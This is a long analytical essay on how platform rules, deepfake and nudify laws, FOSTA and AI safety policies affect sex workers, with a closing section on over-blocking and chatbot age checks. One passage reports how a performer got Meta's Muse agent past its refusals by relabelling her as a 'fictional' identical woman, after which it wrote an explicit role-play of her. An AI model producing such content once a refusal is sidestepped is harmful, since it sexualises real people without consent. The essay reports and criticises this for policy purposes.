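OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit sexual content about anyone under 18, even in fiction, and Anthropic reports child abuse images to the authorities. OpenAI also forbids sexual role-play by minors. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025), and in November 2026 it released a tool for detecting child abuse images (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). These rules respond to serious harms, and they barely affect adult sex workers as long as the systems can recognise adults. Protecting minors is a good reason to withhold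 erotica from a user who may be 14, but a much weaker reason to withhold safety advice, which a trafficked 14-year-old may need more than anyone.

Recognising adults is itself a classification problem. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a stricter ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 and said it would try to enrol young users automatically. An adult the system mistakes for a teenager will also get the stricter version. If correcting the mistake requires an identity document, an escort who keeps her legal name separate from her work may decide to put up with the restrictions.

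## Where do the rules protect sex workers too little?

Rules on sexual content protect sex workers least when somebody else uses their pictures or identity. Most of these rules depend on how sexual a post is. Software can estimate that from the post itself, but it usually can't tell whether the person pictured agreed to its publication. An impostor can use an escort's clothed photos on a fake account without breaking any rule on nudity, while the platform may hide the escort's real account over something she posted last year. Some sex workers in *Posting Into the Void* described roughly this situation.

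New laws on deepfakes and "nudify" tools address some of these harms, but they work better for victims who have never published nude pictures than for those who sell them.

### Stolen pictures and real names

*Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (Hamilton, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda for computer security specialists, describes the main threats. One is content theft, in which someone republishes a worker's pictures, videos or advertising text without her consent. She loses sales, and she may also be in danger. For example, a client may arrive expecting a service she doesn't offer because a fraudster used her photos to advertise it.

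Sex workers also risk exposure of their legal name, their address or the fact that they do sex work. The agenda illustrates this with composite characters. A consultant from the sex work community based them on earlier research and real experiences. One of them, M, runs a legal BDSM business but comes from a country where being queer is a crime. Other sites have copied the photos from M's advertisements, and M can't get them taken down. If someone in M's home country recognised M in the photos, M's family could face violence. Another character, R, could lose custody of her toddlers if her ex-husband found out about her work, so she blocks her entire home country from seeing the pictures she sells.

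Clients can expose sex workers, for example by secretly recording a meeting, and exposure makes stalking easier. Sex workers try to protect themselves by watermarking pictures, setting up search alerts for their stage names, or putting a client's name into a video made for him so that they can trace a leak. These methods mostly reveal a theft after it has happened. The worker then needs help from a platform, but Hamilton and colleagues report that mainstream platforms abruptly close sex workers' accounts and fail to support them when other users harass them.

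### Whose body is in a deepfake?

A sexual deepfake can involve two people who never agreed to it. In a face swap, software replaces the performer's face in an existing pornographic video with someone else's. The woman whose face appears suffers the more obvious harm, since viewers may believe she made the video. But the performer agreed only to appear in the original video, and a stranger is now using her body to humiliate another woman.

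Newer image generators learn what bodies look like from very large collections of images. They don't need a particular video to make a fake, so the body in it may not match any one performer. Performers usually can't find out whether their pictures were in the collection, because the leading developers reveal little about their training data.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many adult performers these practices affect. Counts of deepfake victims tend to miss performers because they identify victims by the faces shown. If deepfakes put the faces of 100 celebrities on the bodies of 400 performers, a count by face would include only the 100 celebrities. Surveys of the public reach too few sex workers to produce an estimate either. The British survey of internet-based sex workers asked about misuse of information they had put online, but it dates from 2017, when deepfakes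 had barely appeared.

People can also copy a performer's face or personality. In July 2026 Meta released an image generator that let users make pictures from public Instagram accounts unless the owners opted out. Meta withdrew it after three days, following objections from actors, their union SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency CAA, according to *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026). Adult performers who advertise on Instagram need public accounts, so they benefited from Hollywood's complaint, though their own complaints have had less success.

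### Muse plays Vanniall

Vanniall, an adult performer in New York, had heard from fans that they used chatbots to practise talking to her. To find out what such a fan would experience, she posed as one with Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Cole (2026) reported the results in *No One Is Like This*, published by 404 Media in November.

Muse first summarised Vanniall's public life, including that she constantly has to appeal to keep her Instagram account, which has more than 100,000 followers, and that she often can't get deepfakes of herself removed. Muse then agreed to play her at a convention.

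The supposed fan asked for a Vanniall who never said no to anything, and Muse refused. The fan suggested that Muse look up what Vanniall does in her work and let the character consent on that basis. Muse refused again, saying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But it then created a "fictional" woman identical to Vanniall and wrote an explicit scene in which the character encouraged every advance.

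Vanniall chose the setting deliberately. At a real convention, a drunk fan had grabbed her and pulled her towards the bathrooms, letting go only when she mentioned security. She wanted to see whether Muse would discourage a man like that. Her fake fan even said he wanted to learn how to talk to women, but the character never asked him to stop. Vanniall's schedule is public, so a man who had rehearsed this scene could easily find her.

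Cole got a similar result from a similar test, according to her December podcast page, *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)*. A few tests by people looking for a failure can't show how often Muse does this, but they do show that a user could get around the refusals by calling the same woman fictional. Nobody knows whether such role-play makes fans more likely to harass performers. The podcast page also mentions a later reply in which Muse wrote that it had known it was crossing a line. That reply is weak evidence of why Muse wrote the scene, because chatbots often agree with users who accuse them of something.

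Meta had warning of this kind of problem. A Reuters investigation, summarised by The Express Tribune, had found chatbots on Meta's platforms that insisted they were real celebrities, made sexual advances and suggested meeting in person. Users had built many of them, but a Meta employee had built at least three.

### Meta's rules for Muse and for performers

Meta allows adults to have sexual conversations with its AI, Muse. In October 2026, adult creators complained to WIRED that Meta permitted this while restricting their own accounts. *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026) describes creators whose Instagram accounts Meta had repeatedly restricted. Meta replied that a private conversation between an adult and an AI differs from promoting services on a social network, according to *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026).

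The written rules reflect this distinction. Muse's terms require users to be at least 18 and prohibit intimate images made or shared without consent and violations of other people's privacy. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta restricts offers of sexual services, requests for sexual content and detailed descriptions of sex. It shows some links to adult subscription sites only to adults. Its nudity rules cover AI-generated pictures as well as photographs, so a user who posted an AI-generated nude would face the same rules as Vanniall.

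Meta's distinction between public posts and private chats is reasonable if we consider only the people who read them. An explicit public post may reach a 14-year-old or someone who doesn't want to see it, whereas a private chat reaches one adult who asked for it. But the distinction doesn't address Vanniall's later complaint, because she was the subject of the chat and had not agreed to it. Privacy makes her position worse, because a performer can't object to a role-play she never sees.

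Meta also has trouble enforcing its rules against advertisers. Indicator's *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta* identified over 1,000 rule-breaking ads for nudify services, which make fake nude images of people without their consent. Most of the ads were placed after Meta had announced new ways to detect them, and Meta removed them when Indicator pointed them out. The count doesn't measure what share of such ads Meta catches, but it shows that a company with strict rules on sexual content can still sell advertising to these services.

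Cole wrote in December that Vanniall, since speaking out, had faced more restrictions on her Instagram and Facebook accounts than ever before. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, because publicity also attracts trolls, whose reports could have triggered the restrictions.

### Forty-eight hours

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this removal rule.

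The person in the image, or someone acting for her, has to sign the request, identify the image and say where it is. She also has to state in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication, and give contact details.

A request under the Take It Down Act could have helped the 13-year-old boy whose video Twitter left up. Unlike a claim under FOSTA, such a request doesn't depend on the website having taken part in the abuse. A trafficking survivor could also use the Act to have images her exploiter published removed.

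Sex workers can request removal under the Act. If a subscriber copies a performer's paid video to a free site, she appears to have a good case for removal, because she agreed to the first publication but not the second. The criminal part of the Act is less useful to her because, for real images, it doesn't apply to anything the person "voluntarily exposed" in a public or commercial setting. A prosecutor might think that includes every video she has sold.

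Even quick removals may not protect a performer enough. If thieves post a copy on a new site every day, she finds each one at once, and every site takes the full 48 hours to remove it, two copies will be online at any given time. She also has to keep searching for them, and sites run from countries beyond the commission's practical reach may ignore her requests.

False requests are the other problem. A stalker can claim to be the performer, or to act for her, and ask a site to remove videos she published herself. The Act protects a site that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. It doesn't require the site to hear from whoever posted the image, or to restore it by any deadline. US copyright law has a similar removal process, but it lets whoever posted the material challenge a removal and makes people liable for knowingly false claims.

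The formula that explained why Craigslist closed whole sections applies here too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a video is worth $50 to a site and that refusing a valid removal request would cost it an average of $50,000. The site does better by removing the video unless it is at least 99.9% sure that the request is false. This incentive helps performers get stolen videos taken down, but it also lets a stalker get a performer's legitimate videos taken down by filing false requests.

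There is no public count of false requests under the Act, and the removal duty is only a few months old. But people who reported a San Francisco bar for human trafficking would probably be willing to misuse this process too.

Adult sites could catch some false removal requests by checking the requester's identity against the performer records that Mastercard's rules require. If the two don't match, the site could hide the video briefly while it contacts the performer. General social networks don't have these records. Requiring identity documents for every request would stop some stalkers, but it would also deter performers who don't want a company to connect their legal names with their work.

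### Minnesota's ban on nudify tools

Minnesota's law aims to stop fakes before anyone makes them. It punishes the companies that provide the tools, whereas laws against deepfakes usually punish the people who use them, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). The law bans tools that generate a realistic "intimate part" that wasn't in the original image of an identifiable person. Victims can sue for damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 per violation. The law exempts software that requires substantial technological or artistic skill from a human creator, according to the official *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026). The state Senate passed the bill unanimously, and all but one House member supported it.

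xAI sued in July 2026, days before the law took effect. It accepted that the state may ban the distribution of AI nudes made without consent. But it objected that the law also covers images to which the depicted person agreed, and even images she made of herself. It also objected that "intimate part" includes body parts people routinely show in public, and that a company gets no protection for making a good-faith effort to prevent misuse. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

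Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, replied that using AI to make nude images of people "against their will is appalling". That doesn't address the objection about consent. In August the state asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI had no standing to sue and that the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On September 4 the judge refused to suspend the law, finding that the public interest tipped "steeply" in the state's favour. The judge didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. On October 2 a federal appeals court blocked enforcement while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI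 Appeals* (2026), so neither court has settled the objection.

For sex workers, the objection is valid but probably not very important. A performer who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The ban would mostly affect performers who want to make nude pictures cheaply from clothed photos, or sell an AI version of themselves. A company facing $500,000 penalties might also block lawful edits, such as retouching a nude photo.

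There is a good argument against making an exception for consent. A nudify tool can't tell whether the user is the woman in the photo, so it would have to take the user's word or check their identity. A man who wants to make a nude image of a colleague would lie, and many performers would dislike an identity check.

The gaps in Minnesota's law may matter more to sex workers than its breadth. Because the law covers only intimate parts that weren't in the original image, it doesn't seem to stop an AI tool from turning a nude photo that a performer sold into a fake of her in a sex act she never performed. That fake could be just as humiliating as one made from a clothed photo. The Take It Down Act might help her, but only once someone publishes the fake.

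It also does little for the performer whose body appears under someone else's face. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606*, an earlier version of the bill, sets the test as whether a reasonable person would believe that the intimate part "belongs to the identifiable individual". In a convincing face swap, viewers believe that it belongs to the woman whose face they see, so the test protects her and not the performer whose body is shown.

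Neither law would have stopped the text of Muse's role-play, because both cover only images and video.

### Why complaints fail

A sex worker who finds a fake pornographic video of herself first has to persuade a moderator that it is fake. A moderator who knows that she makes pornography may assume that she made the video herself. An office worker would face less doubt, because people don't expect such videos of her to exist.

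People may also believe that anyone who publishes one sexual image has agreed to everything that follows. Hamilton and colleagues reject this, noting that agreeing to share an image once doesn't permit the recipient to spread it without limit. In its second refusal, Muse similarly distinguished Vanniall's work from her consent. Officers and moderators can hold this belief too, and those who do will see a stolen video as a dispute over sales, even if it has exposed the performer's identity to her family.

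Going to the police is risky for anyone whose work is illegal. In most US states, an escort who reports a fake made from her advertisement photos has to explain what the advertisement was for. She may risk arrest, as the robbed woman in COYOTE's survey did. A migrant may also fear deportation. Webcam performers face less risk because their work is legal, but an investigation could still reveal that work to an employer or a former husband.

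She may also have to reveal her legal name. The Take It Down Act requires a signature but doesn't say it must be her legal name, so platforms could accept a stage name with a working email address. A lawsuit for damages under Minnesota's law would be harder to keep private, since courts normally expect plaintiffs to identify themselves. R, the mother in the research agenda, might decide that a public court file is more dangerous to her than the fake.

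These obstacles compound. If half of victims are willing to complain, half of those can prove who they are, and half of those are believed, only one victim in eight gets help. These fractions are made up, and no study has measured the real ones for sex workers. But a platform that judged the problem by the complaints it upheld would greatly underestimate it.

A platform could remove one of the obstacles by letting a performer prove her identity through her working account. It could send her a code to post there, which would show that she controls the account without revealing her legal name. But if the platform has already closed the account, she has lost her audience and also the easiest way to prove that an impostor isn't her.

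## Who was heard when the rules were written?

Before Congress passed FOSTA, it heard from trafficking survivors and their families, prosecutors, police and technology companies, and most of these groups got something they had asked for. Sex workers warned about the bill in the press, but the witness lists of two important hearings include no sex workers' organisation. Regulators and AI companies have since invited more people to comment on their rules, though it is often hard to tell whether the comments changed anything.

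### The witnesses

In September 2017 Yvonne Ambrose told the Senate Commerce Committee about her daughter, Desiree Robinson, who had hoped to become a doctor in the Air Force. A pimp advertised Desiree on Backpage as a "new girl in town". On Christmas Eve 2016, when she was 16, a 32-year-old man who had answered the advertisement beat, raped and murdered her. Senator Blumenthal later said that her story had helped the bill win the committee's unanimous approval.

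According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 1693, the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act of 2017* (2019), the other witnesses from outside the Senate were California's attorney general; a lawyer from NCMEC; a lawyer from the Internet Association, which represented large technology companies; and Eric Goldman, the law professor who later criticised FOSTA's results. Police, survivors, nurses, hotel owners, Oracle and Disney sent letters.

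A House subcommittee heard Goldman and the NCMEC lawyer again that November, along with Representative Wagner, a state investigator and the head of a charity for trafficking victims. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Latest Developments in Combating Online Sex Trafficking* (2018) lists no witness or submission from a sex workers' group. Goldman could explain the legal risks to websites, but neither hearing had a witness from a group whose members used those sites to screen clients.

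### What each group got

The families mainly wanted to be able to sue. Kubiiki Pride had found explicit photographs of her missing 14-year-old daughter on Backpage and asked the company to take them down. According to Senator Rob Portman, Backpage refused because she hadn't paid for the advertisement, and a court then dismissed the family's lawsuit because of Section 230. The House bill had lost some of the lawsuit provisions that victims' groups wanted, so Representative Mimi Walters proposed an amendment to restore them. The amendment became part of the law.

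Wagner told the House that prosecutors often preferred to charge websites under prostitution laws because trafficking was hard to prove from advertisements, which rarely reveal force or a child's real age. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee said the committee had "worked directly with prosecutors" (House Judiciary Committee, *Goodlatte Statement on FOSTA Passage*, 2018). This helps explain why a law against trafficking also covers websites that promote prostitution between consenting adults. The law addressed a real problem for prosecutors, but it shifted much of the risk to sex workers.

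Technology companies wanted changes too. The Internet Association's statement for the Senate hearing, *Working Together to Combat Sex Trafficking*, supported the bill's goals but asked for "targeted amendments". The trade group endorsed the bill after senators raised the level of intent that a prosecutor would have to prove. Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg also supported it. Senator Ron Wyden, who had co-written Section 230, suspected that Facebook liked the bill because smaller competitors couldn't afford the lawsuits, but he offered no direct evidence.

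### Warnings before the vote

The Justice Department supported FOSTA, although Reason (2018) listed it among the objectors. In a letter dated February 27, 2018, the day the House voted, the department objected to three parts of the bill. Its objections to the new definition of "participation in a venture" and to covering past conduct had no effect on the final text.

The department's third objection, which concerned sex workers, was that the new prostitution crime was "broader than necessary" because it could apply to someone who used a mobile phone to manage local transactions between consenting adults. It proposed limiting the crime to people who own, manage or operate an online service, and the final law has this limit. The letter, printed in the U.S. Congress record of the debate, was a better defence of some people in the sex trade than anything the two hearings produced. But the department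 objected because the federal government had little interest in such cases, not because the crime might endanger anyone.

Other critics complained about the hurry. A February letter published by the R Street Institute (2018) urged House leaders not to merge their bill with the Senate's, which had bypassed the Senate Judiciary Committee. The House merged them anyway, through the Walters amendment, and passed the result 388 to 25. Jezebel's *What Sex Workers Know That Congress Doesn't* reports that sex workers' advocates had feared this outcome because the final bill could keep the House's language on prostitution, which didn't require proof of coercion. In The Nation's *New Legislation Aimed at Fighting Trafficking on Digital Platforms*, another critic warned that losing online platforms always leads to more violence and greater health risks.

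Senators received a similar warning on March 12, when the ACLU wrote to them that the bill could affect sex workers with no connection to trafficking, including their efforts to prevent violence. Blumenthal responded to this kind of concern on the Senate floor, saying the bill would not criminalise information that helps people in the sex trade avoid violence or HIV, because a website's operator would have to intend to facilitate prostitution. The D.C. Circuit read the law in much the same way, but not until 2023. An explicit exception in the text could have reassured websites in 2018.

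Wyden predicted that traffickers would move to "the dark web, the dark alleys, and overseas". He was right about the move overseas, but buyers could find the foreign sites on Google without using the dark web. Wyden also proposed an amendment to give federal investigators and prosecutors $20 million a year for five years to pursue people who facilitate sex trafficking. Police groups opposed it because any change would send the bill back to the House, where they expected it to fail. The amendment was defeated by 78 votes to 21, according to the U.S. Congress record.

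The Senate then passed FOSTA by 97 votes to 2. Wyden and Rand Paul voted against it (Senate Press Gallery, 2018). Wyden said the Senate would "come to deeply regret" the bill.

### Why sex workers had so little influence

A witness at a congressional hearing normally gives her name and appears on video, and her testimony becomes part of a permanent public record. A trafficking survivor who does this may have to relive terrible experiences in front of strangers. A working escort may also have to admit to a crime. Her landlord could evict her, and a former husband could use the transcript in a custody case.

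Congress can accept evidence from people who don't give their full names. The House record of February 27 includes a statement of support signed by "J.S.", a survivor of child sex trafficking, and by two parents who gave only the initial of their surname. Sex workers could have sent letters this way. But a letter signed with initials has less effect than a mother speaking about her murdered daughter, and an organisation still has to collect the letters and persuade a politician to use them.

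Few politicians had much reason to help sex workers. Ro Khanna, one of the 25 House members who opposed FOSTA, told Roll Call that sex workers were "not a voting bloc" or a donor bloc and had no lobbyists (*Sex workers, sidelined in last Section 230 debate, seek a seat*, 2021). Kate D'Adamo, of the advocacy group Reframe Health and Justice, said in the same article that supporters of criminalisation had people regularly meeting with congressional offices and sex workers didn't.

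COYOTE RI's *Sex Worker Demands 2024 2025* (2024) disputes part of this. The group estimates that the US has about two million sex workers and calls them "a significant voting bloc". But if two million people were spread evenly across the 435 House districts, each district would have about 4,600, or roughly 0.6% of its residents. Shah's estimate of one million would halve both figures. Some sex workers can't vote because they aren't citizens, and many won't tell a candidate what they do. Better-organised groups can make up for small numbers with money or well-known allies, but a politician who allies with sex workers risks being accused of defending traffickers. In the Senate debate, even Wyden made a point of saying that he took "a backseat to no one" in fighting trafficking.

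FOSTA pushed some sex workers into politics. D'Adamo helped to organise the first Sex Workers Day of Advocacy on Capitol Hill in 2018, but Trump had already signed the law. By 2021 sex workers' groups had joined a coalition of more than 70 organisations that opposed further changes to Section 230.

### Survivors don't all agree

Trafficking survivors weren't a powerful lobby either. Backpage had defeated them in court for years, and they were heard largely because senators and state attorneys general took up their cause. Celebrities then joined in, including the comedian Amy Schumer, who used the hashtag #ListenToSurvivors to urge people to call their representatives.

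But survivors disagreed about what Congress should do. Ambrose and many others wanted the bill, while Reason reported that some survivors and victims' organisations objected to it. Survivors' groups are divided too. Melanie Thompson works for an organisation that rejects the term "sex work", while COYOTE, which includes survivors and sex workers, wants Congress to repeal FOSTA. Some people are both survivors and sex workers, and their views may depend on how they entered the trade and whether they could leave.

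No single organisation can therefore speak for everyone the law affects, and people still under a trafficker's control can't speak to a committee at all. A committee that hears only from Thompson's side will learn little about screening, and one that hears only from COYOTE's side may underestimate how easily a trafficker can use the same website.

### The study that Congress didn't order

FOSTA required a study of its own effects. Representative Sheila Jackson Lee proposed that GAO examine whether victims were receiving damages and restitution, and the resulting 2021 report found that the law's provisions for both had almost never been used. But Congress hadn't asked GAO to find out whether the law had harmed sex workers.

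In 2019, Khanna and Warren introduced a bill to fill this gap, the *SAFE SEX Workers Study Act*. According to Senator Warren's office, the bill would require the federal health department to study how FOSTA had affected sex workers' health, housing, income, dealings with the police, and ability to negotiate with clients, and to ask about exploitation and trafficking. The Justice Department would study whether the law had helped or hindered trafficking investigations, and whether victims had managed to sue websites. Both departments would have one year to report.

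Under this design, the health department would rely on interviews with organisations that serve sex workers and on surveys those organisations carry out. This would reach people who distrust the government, but it would probably repeat the sampling problems of the existing surveys. One year would also be too short to follow workers over time. The Justice Department's half might be more useful, because the department could examine case files that outside researchers can't see.

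The bill gained 18 co-sponsors in its first Congress but was still in committee in both chambers the year after its introduction, according to The Hill's *Sex workers warn of unintended consequences in Section 230 fight*. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins every two years, so supporters have had to reintroduce it. The Daily Beast's *Want to Fix Big Tech* describes a later version whose sponsors included Wyden and Representative Barbara Lee. There is no sign that either chamber has voted on it, and it has not become law.

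Congress meanwhile kept proposing changes to Section 230. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* (2021) counted more than 20 proposals in the first months of one Congress, with "practically no discussion" of what FOSTA had done. When GAO reported that prosecutors had used the new crime only once, critics felt vindicated. The report supported their prediction that prosecutors didn't need the law, but it didn't test their prediction that sex workers would suffer. D'Adamo made a similar point in Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* when she asked for a study of "the community side".

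### Britain asks for comments

Britain gave sex workers a formal chance to comment only after Parliament had made the most important decision. An amendment to the Online Safety Bill added "inciting or controlling prostitution for gain" to the crimes that platforms must give priority to preventing. Refinery29's *Banning Online Ads Will Make Sex Work More Dangerous* reports campaigners' fears that platforms would delete legitimate advertisements to avoid fines. After the bill became law, the communications regulator Ofcom consulted the public on how platforms should comply.

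The Sex Workers Union surveyed its members and sent Ofcom the results. Of those who answered, 88% were worried about the prostitution offences and 92% thought the law on extreme pornography, or how to comply with it, was unclear. The union didn't say how many people answered, so the percentages are hard to interpret. The comments are more informative. One member feared that prosecutors could accuse sex workers of profiting from prostitution when they help each other. Another predicted that sites might simply block British users. Clips4Sale did something similar with hundreds of videos in November 2026, although under a different law.

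Nordic Model Now, which campaigns against prostitution, told Ofcom almost the opposite. It disputed the regulator's statement that online work had made sex workers safer. It criticised the British survey behind that statement for combining webcam performers with people who meet clients in person, and for asking about monitoring enquiries and screening clients in a single question. Both criticisms are reasonable, since fewer than half of the respondents named screening when asked about their own precautions.

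Nordic Model Now also complained that advertising sites require photo identification from the woman but not the client, so a man with bad reviews can open a new account. It wanted sites to check clients' identity documents and to hide women's phone numbers from anyone who hasn't registered. Many escorts might welcome the identity checks, since they try to identify clients themselves. But the checks would also drive away clients who insist on anonymity, and the workers would lose some income. Ofcom could have asked both groups about this proposal, since they didn't need to agree on whether prostitution should exist to assess it.

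Ofcom published its final rules, with more than 40 safety measures, in December 2024 (*Time for tech firms to act*, 2024). In a letter to people interested in human trafficking, Ofcom wrote that it had received over 200 responses and kept most of its proposed measures. Most of the changes made the measures easier for companies to implement. There is no clear evidence that the union's submission changed any of the measures. Ofcom had no power to grant the union's main request, because Parliament had put the prostitution offences in the Act itself.

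Ofcom has continued to listen. In May 2025 one of its officials attended the launch of a report by Fairwork, an Oxford project on working conditions, about sex workers on OnlyFans, AdultWork, Streamate and Chaturbate. Ofcom's *Readout* (2025) records that 69% of the workers had experienced harassment, 34% publication of their private information and 26% stalking. None of the four platforms formally recognised a union. The official thought Fairwork's method for scoring platforms annually might be useful for an Ofcom report. This effect is modest and came too late for the 2024 rules.

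### When outsiders do change a rule

The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta funds but doesn't control, has had a clearer effect on nudity rules. In October 2020 an automated system removed a Brazilian woman's Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer because some of its photos showed nipples. Meta restored the post and argued that the board no longer needed to decide the case. The board decided it anyway in January 2021, ruled against the removal and recommended clearer rules. Instagram then added breast cancer awareness to the exceptions in its written guidelines.

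The board had two advantages over the groups that wrote to Ofcom. Meta had promised in advance to obey its decisions on individual posts and to answer its recommendations publicly. Its case also concerned cancer, which attracts more sympathy than escorting. But changing the written rule didn't solve the whole problem, since health charities were still complaining about hidden restrictions in 2026.

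In January 2023 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of two posts by a transgender and non-binary couple who were raising money for surgery. Meta had treated the posts as sexual solicitation, although the couple had covered their nipples. The board asked for nudity rules that don't depend on a person's sex or gender, a much larger change than an exception for cancer. Meta restored the posts but kept its general restriction on female nipples.

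### How AI companies consult the public

AI companies have tried to involve ordinary people in writing their rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The model Anthropic trained on the results showed less bias than a comparison model on a test covering nine social categories, and did about as well at language and mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries about its Model Spec and changed some passages that respondents disagreed with.

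But a panel like this can easily miss a small group. If sex workers are 0.8% of women, a representative sample of 1,000 Americans will include about four. They may not mention their work, and the other 996 participants can outvote them. A larger panel wouldn't help much, because sex workers would still be less than 1% of it. To learn what they need, a company would have to invite them specifically and keep their names confidential.

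Companies also ask experts. OpenAI's advisers, investors and staff all objected to its plan for erotic conversations before the company shelved it, so it is unclear whose opinion mattered most. The reported objections don't show what adult performers thought of the plan.

Governments have similar difficulties. The European Union invited nearly 1,000 participants to help with its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but campaign groups complained that the largest AI companies had better access to the people writing it. A company can pay staff to read every draft, which is harder for a sex workers' charity whose only employee also answers the helpline.

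In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described consultation without power over the decision as a form of tokenism. Critics of AI companies now call it "participation-washing" when a company invites people to take part mainly to improve its reputation. An organisation can partly answer this criticism by publishing what each group asked for, what it changed in response and why it refused the rest. In a 2025 submission to the Federal Trade Commission, Woodhull Freedom Foundation quotes a proposal specific enough for an organisation to accept or refuse publicly. Majic and colleagues, whose research Woodhull funded, want to stop payment companies from keeping the money of users who have broken neither the law nor the companies' terms.

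Red-teaming, in which a company asks people to make its model misbehave before release, gives outsiders less power over the rules but can produce evidence that is hard to dismiss. Vanniall did something similar with Muse without being invited. A company that paid performers to run such tests before launch would find some of these failures earlier. But it could still choose not to fix them, and confidentiality agreements could prevent the performers from telling anyone.

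## Which lessons carry over to AI safety rules, and which do not?

The platforms' experience applies most directly to age checks for chatbots and to laws that make AI companies pay for harm to their users. It applies less well to restrictions on advanced biology, where one missed case could kill thousands of people, so blocking many harmless users can still be right. Five lessons might carry over, but each depended on particular conditions, and AI meets only some of them.

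### Five lessons and their conditions

Platforms removed too much because a criminal advertisement could cost them a fortune, while deleting a harmless one cost them almost nothing. An AI company usually loses more than a platform did from a wrong block, since the blocked user may be a paying customer. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke. By August the company had cut the blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Craigslist never had a comparable reason to reopen its personals. But the fear of losing customers only limits over-blocking if those customers are worth enough compared with the penalty, so a law with heavy fines only for failing to block harmful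 content could lead AI companies to over-block as the platforms did.

Coercion doesn't show in a photo, so platforms' classifiers relied on features such as bare skin and flagged look-alikes. A language model can do better because it can read a whole question and distinguish safety advice from an advertisement, which a word list can't. Anthropic achieved the drop in biology blocks by rewriting its classifier's rules and retraining it, which suggests that this ability helps in practice. Intent is still difficult to judge because it may not appear in the text at all. For example, someone who wants to spread a germ has to grow it, but so do scientists making a live vaccine against it.

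Sex advertisements moved to other sites because those sites offered nearly the same service and buyers could easily find them. Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker help he could not find elsewhere. If so, blocking him works better than closing Backpage did, but only until someone releases a comparable model for download. Users could run that model on their own machines, where its developer could neither take it back nor see what they asked. A much weaker model is good enough for erotic conversation, so people refused by one chatbot can probably find another.

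Shadowbans hid mistakes from the people they affected, but some newer AI safeguards are visible to users. Anthropic tells users whenever a classifier sends their question to a weaker model, and OpenAI emails people when it moves their account to its teen version. Pretraining filters are still as hidden as shadowbans. The companies are also less open about how accurate their safeguards are overall. Anthropic's 85% figure measures how often the safeguard fires, and the announcement doesn't include the share of dangerous requests the safeguard misses or the rate of wrong blocks for different groups of users.

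Nobody measured FOSTA's harm properly, because nobody had collected data on sex workers beforehand and few politicians wanted to know. AI companies record a great deal about how people use their products, so they could count wrongly blocked requests from the start. But their records end when the user gives up, so they can't show whether an escort who got no answer about how to screen a client met him anyway.

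### Age checks for chatbots

OpenAI began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as general conversation topics, the time of day and the age of the account. If the estimate is uncertain, the system treats the user as a minor, according to Android Authority. An adult can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona will delete the selfie and document within seven days and that OpenAI will never receive them.

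States are now making such checks compulsory. A law that California's governor signed in September 2026 requires companies either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for children to everyone. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general-purpose ones. Most of its requirements begin in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Colorado has a similar law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

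New York's governor signed a broader law on October 28. It bans 12 types of chatbot features for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The banned features include flattery, personal opinions and the use of personal information from an earlier session. The law's text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets a start date of January 1, 2027, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that said June.

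The New York law also bans outputs that "describe, or facilitate sexually explicit conduct". Congress used the same vague verb, "facilitate", in FOSTA, and a cautious company might decide that advice on using a condom facilitates sex. No company has yet had to interpret the phrase, so this is conjecture.

The penalties are one-sided, since a company faces none for treating an adult as a child. But companies don't seem to be penalized for honest mistakes. The law applies to users the company actually knows are minors and to users whose age it hasn't checked, so a company has probably complied if its approved method mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult. Companies therefore have a strong reason to check every user's age, but not to treat everyone as a suspected minor.

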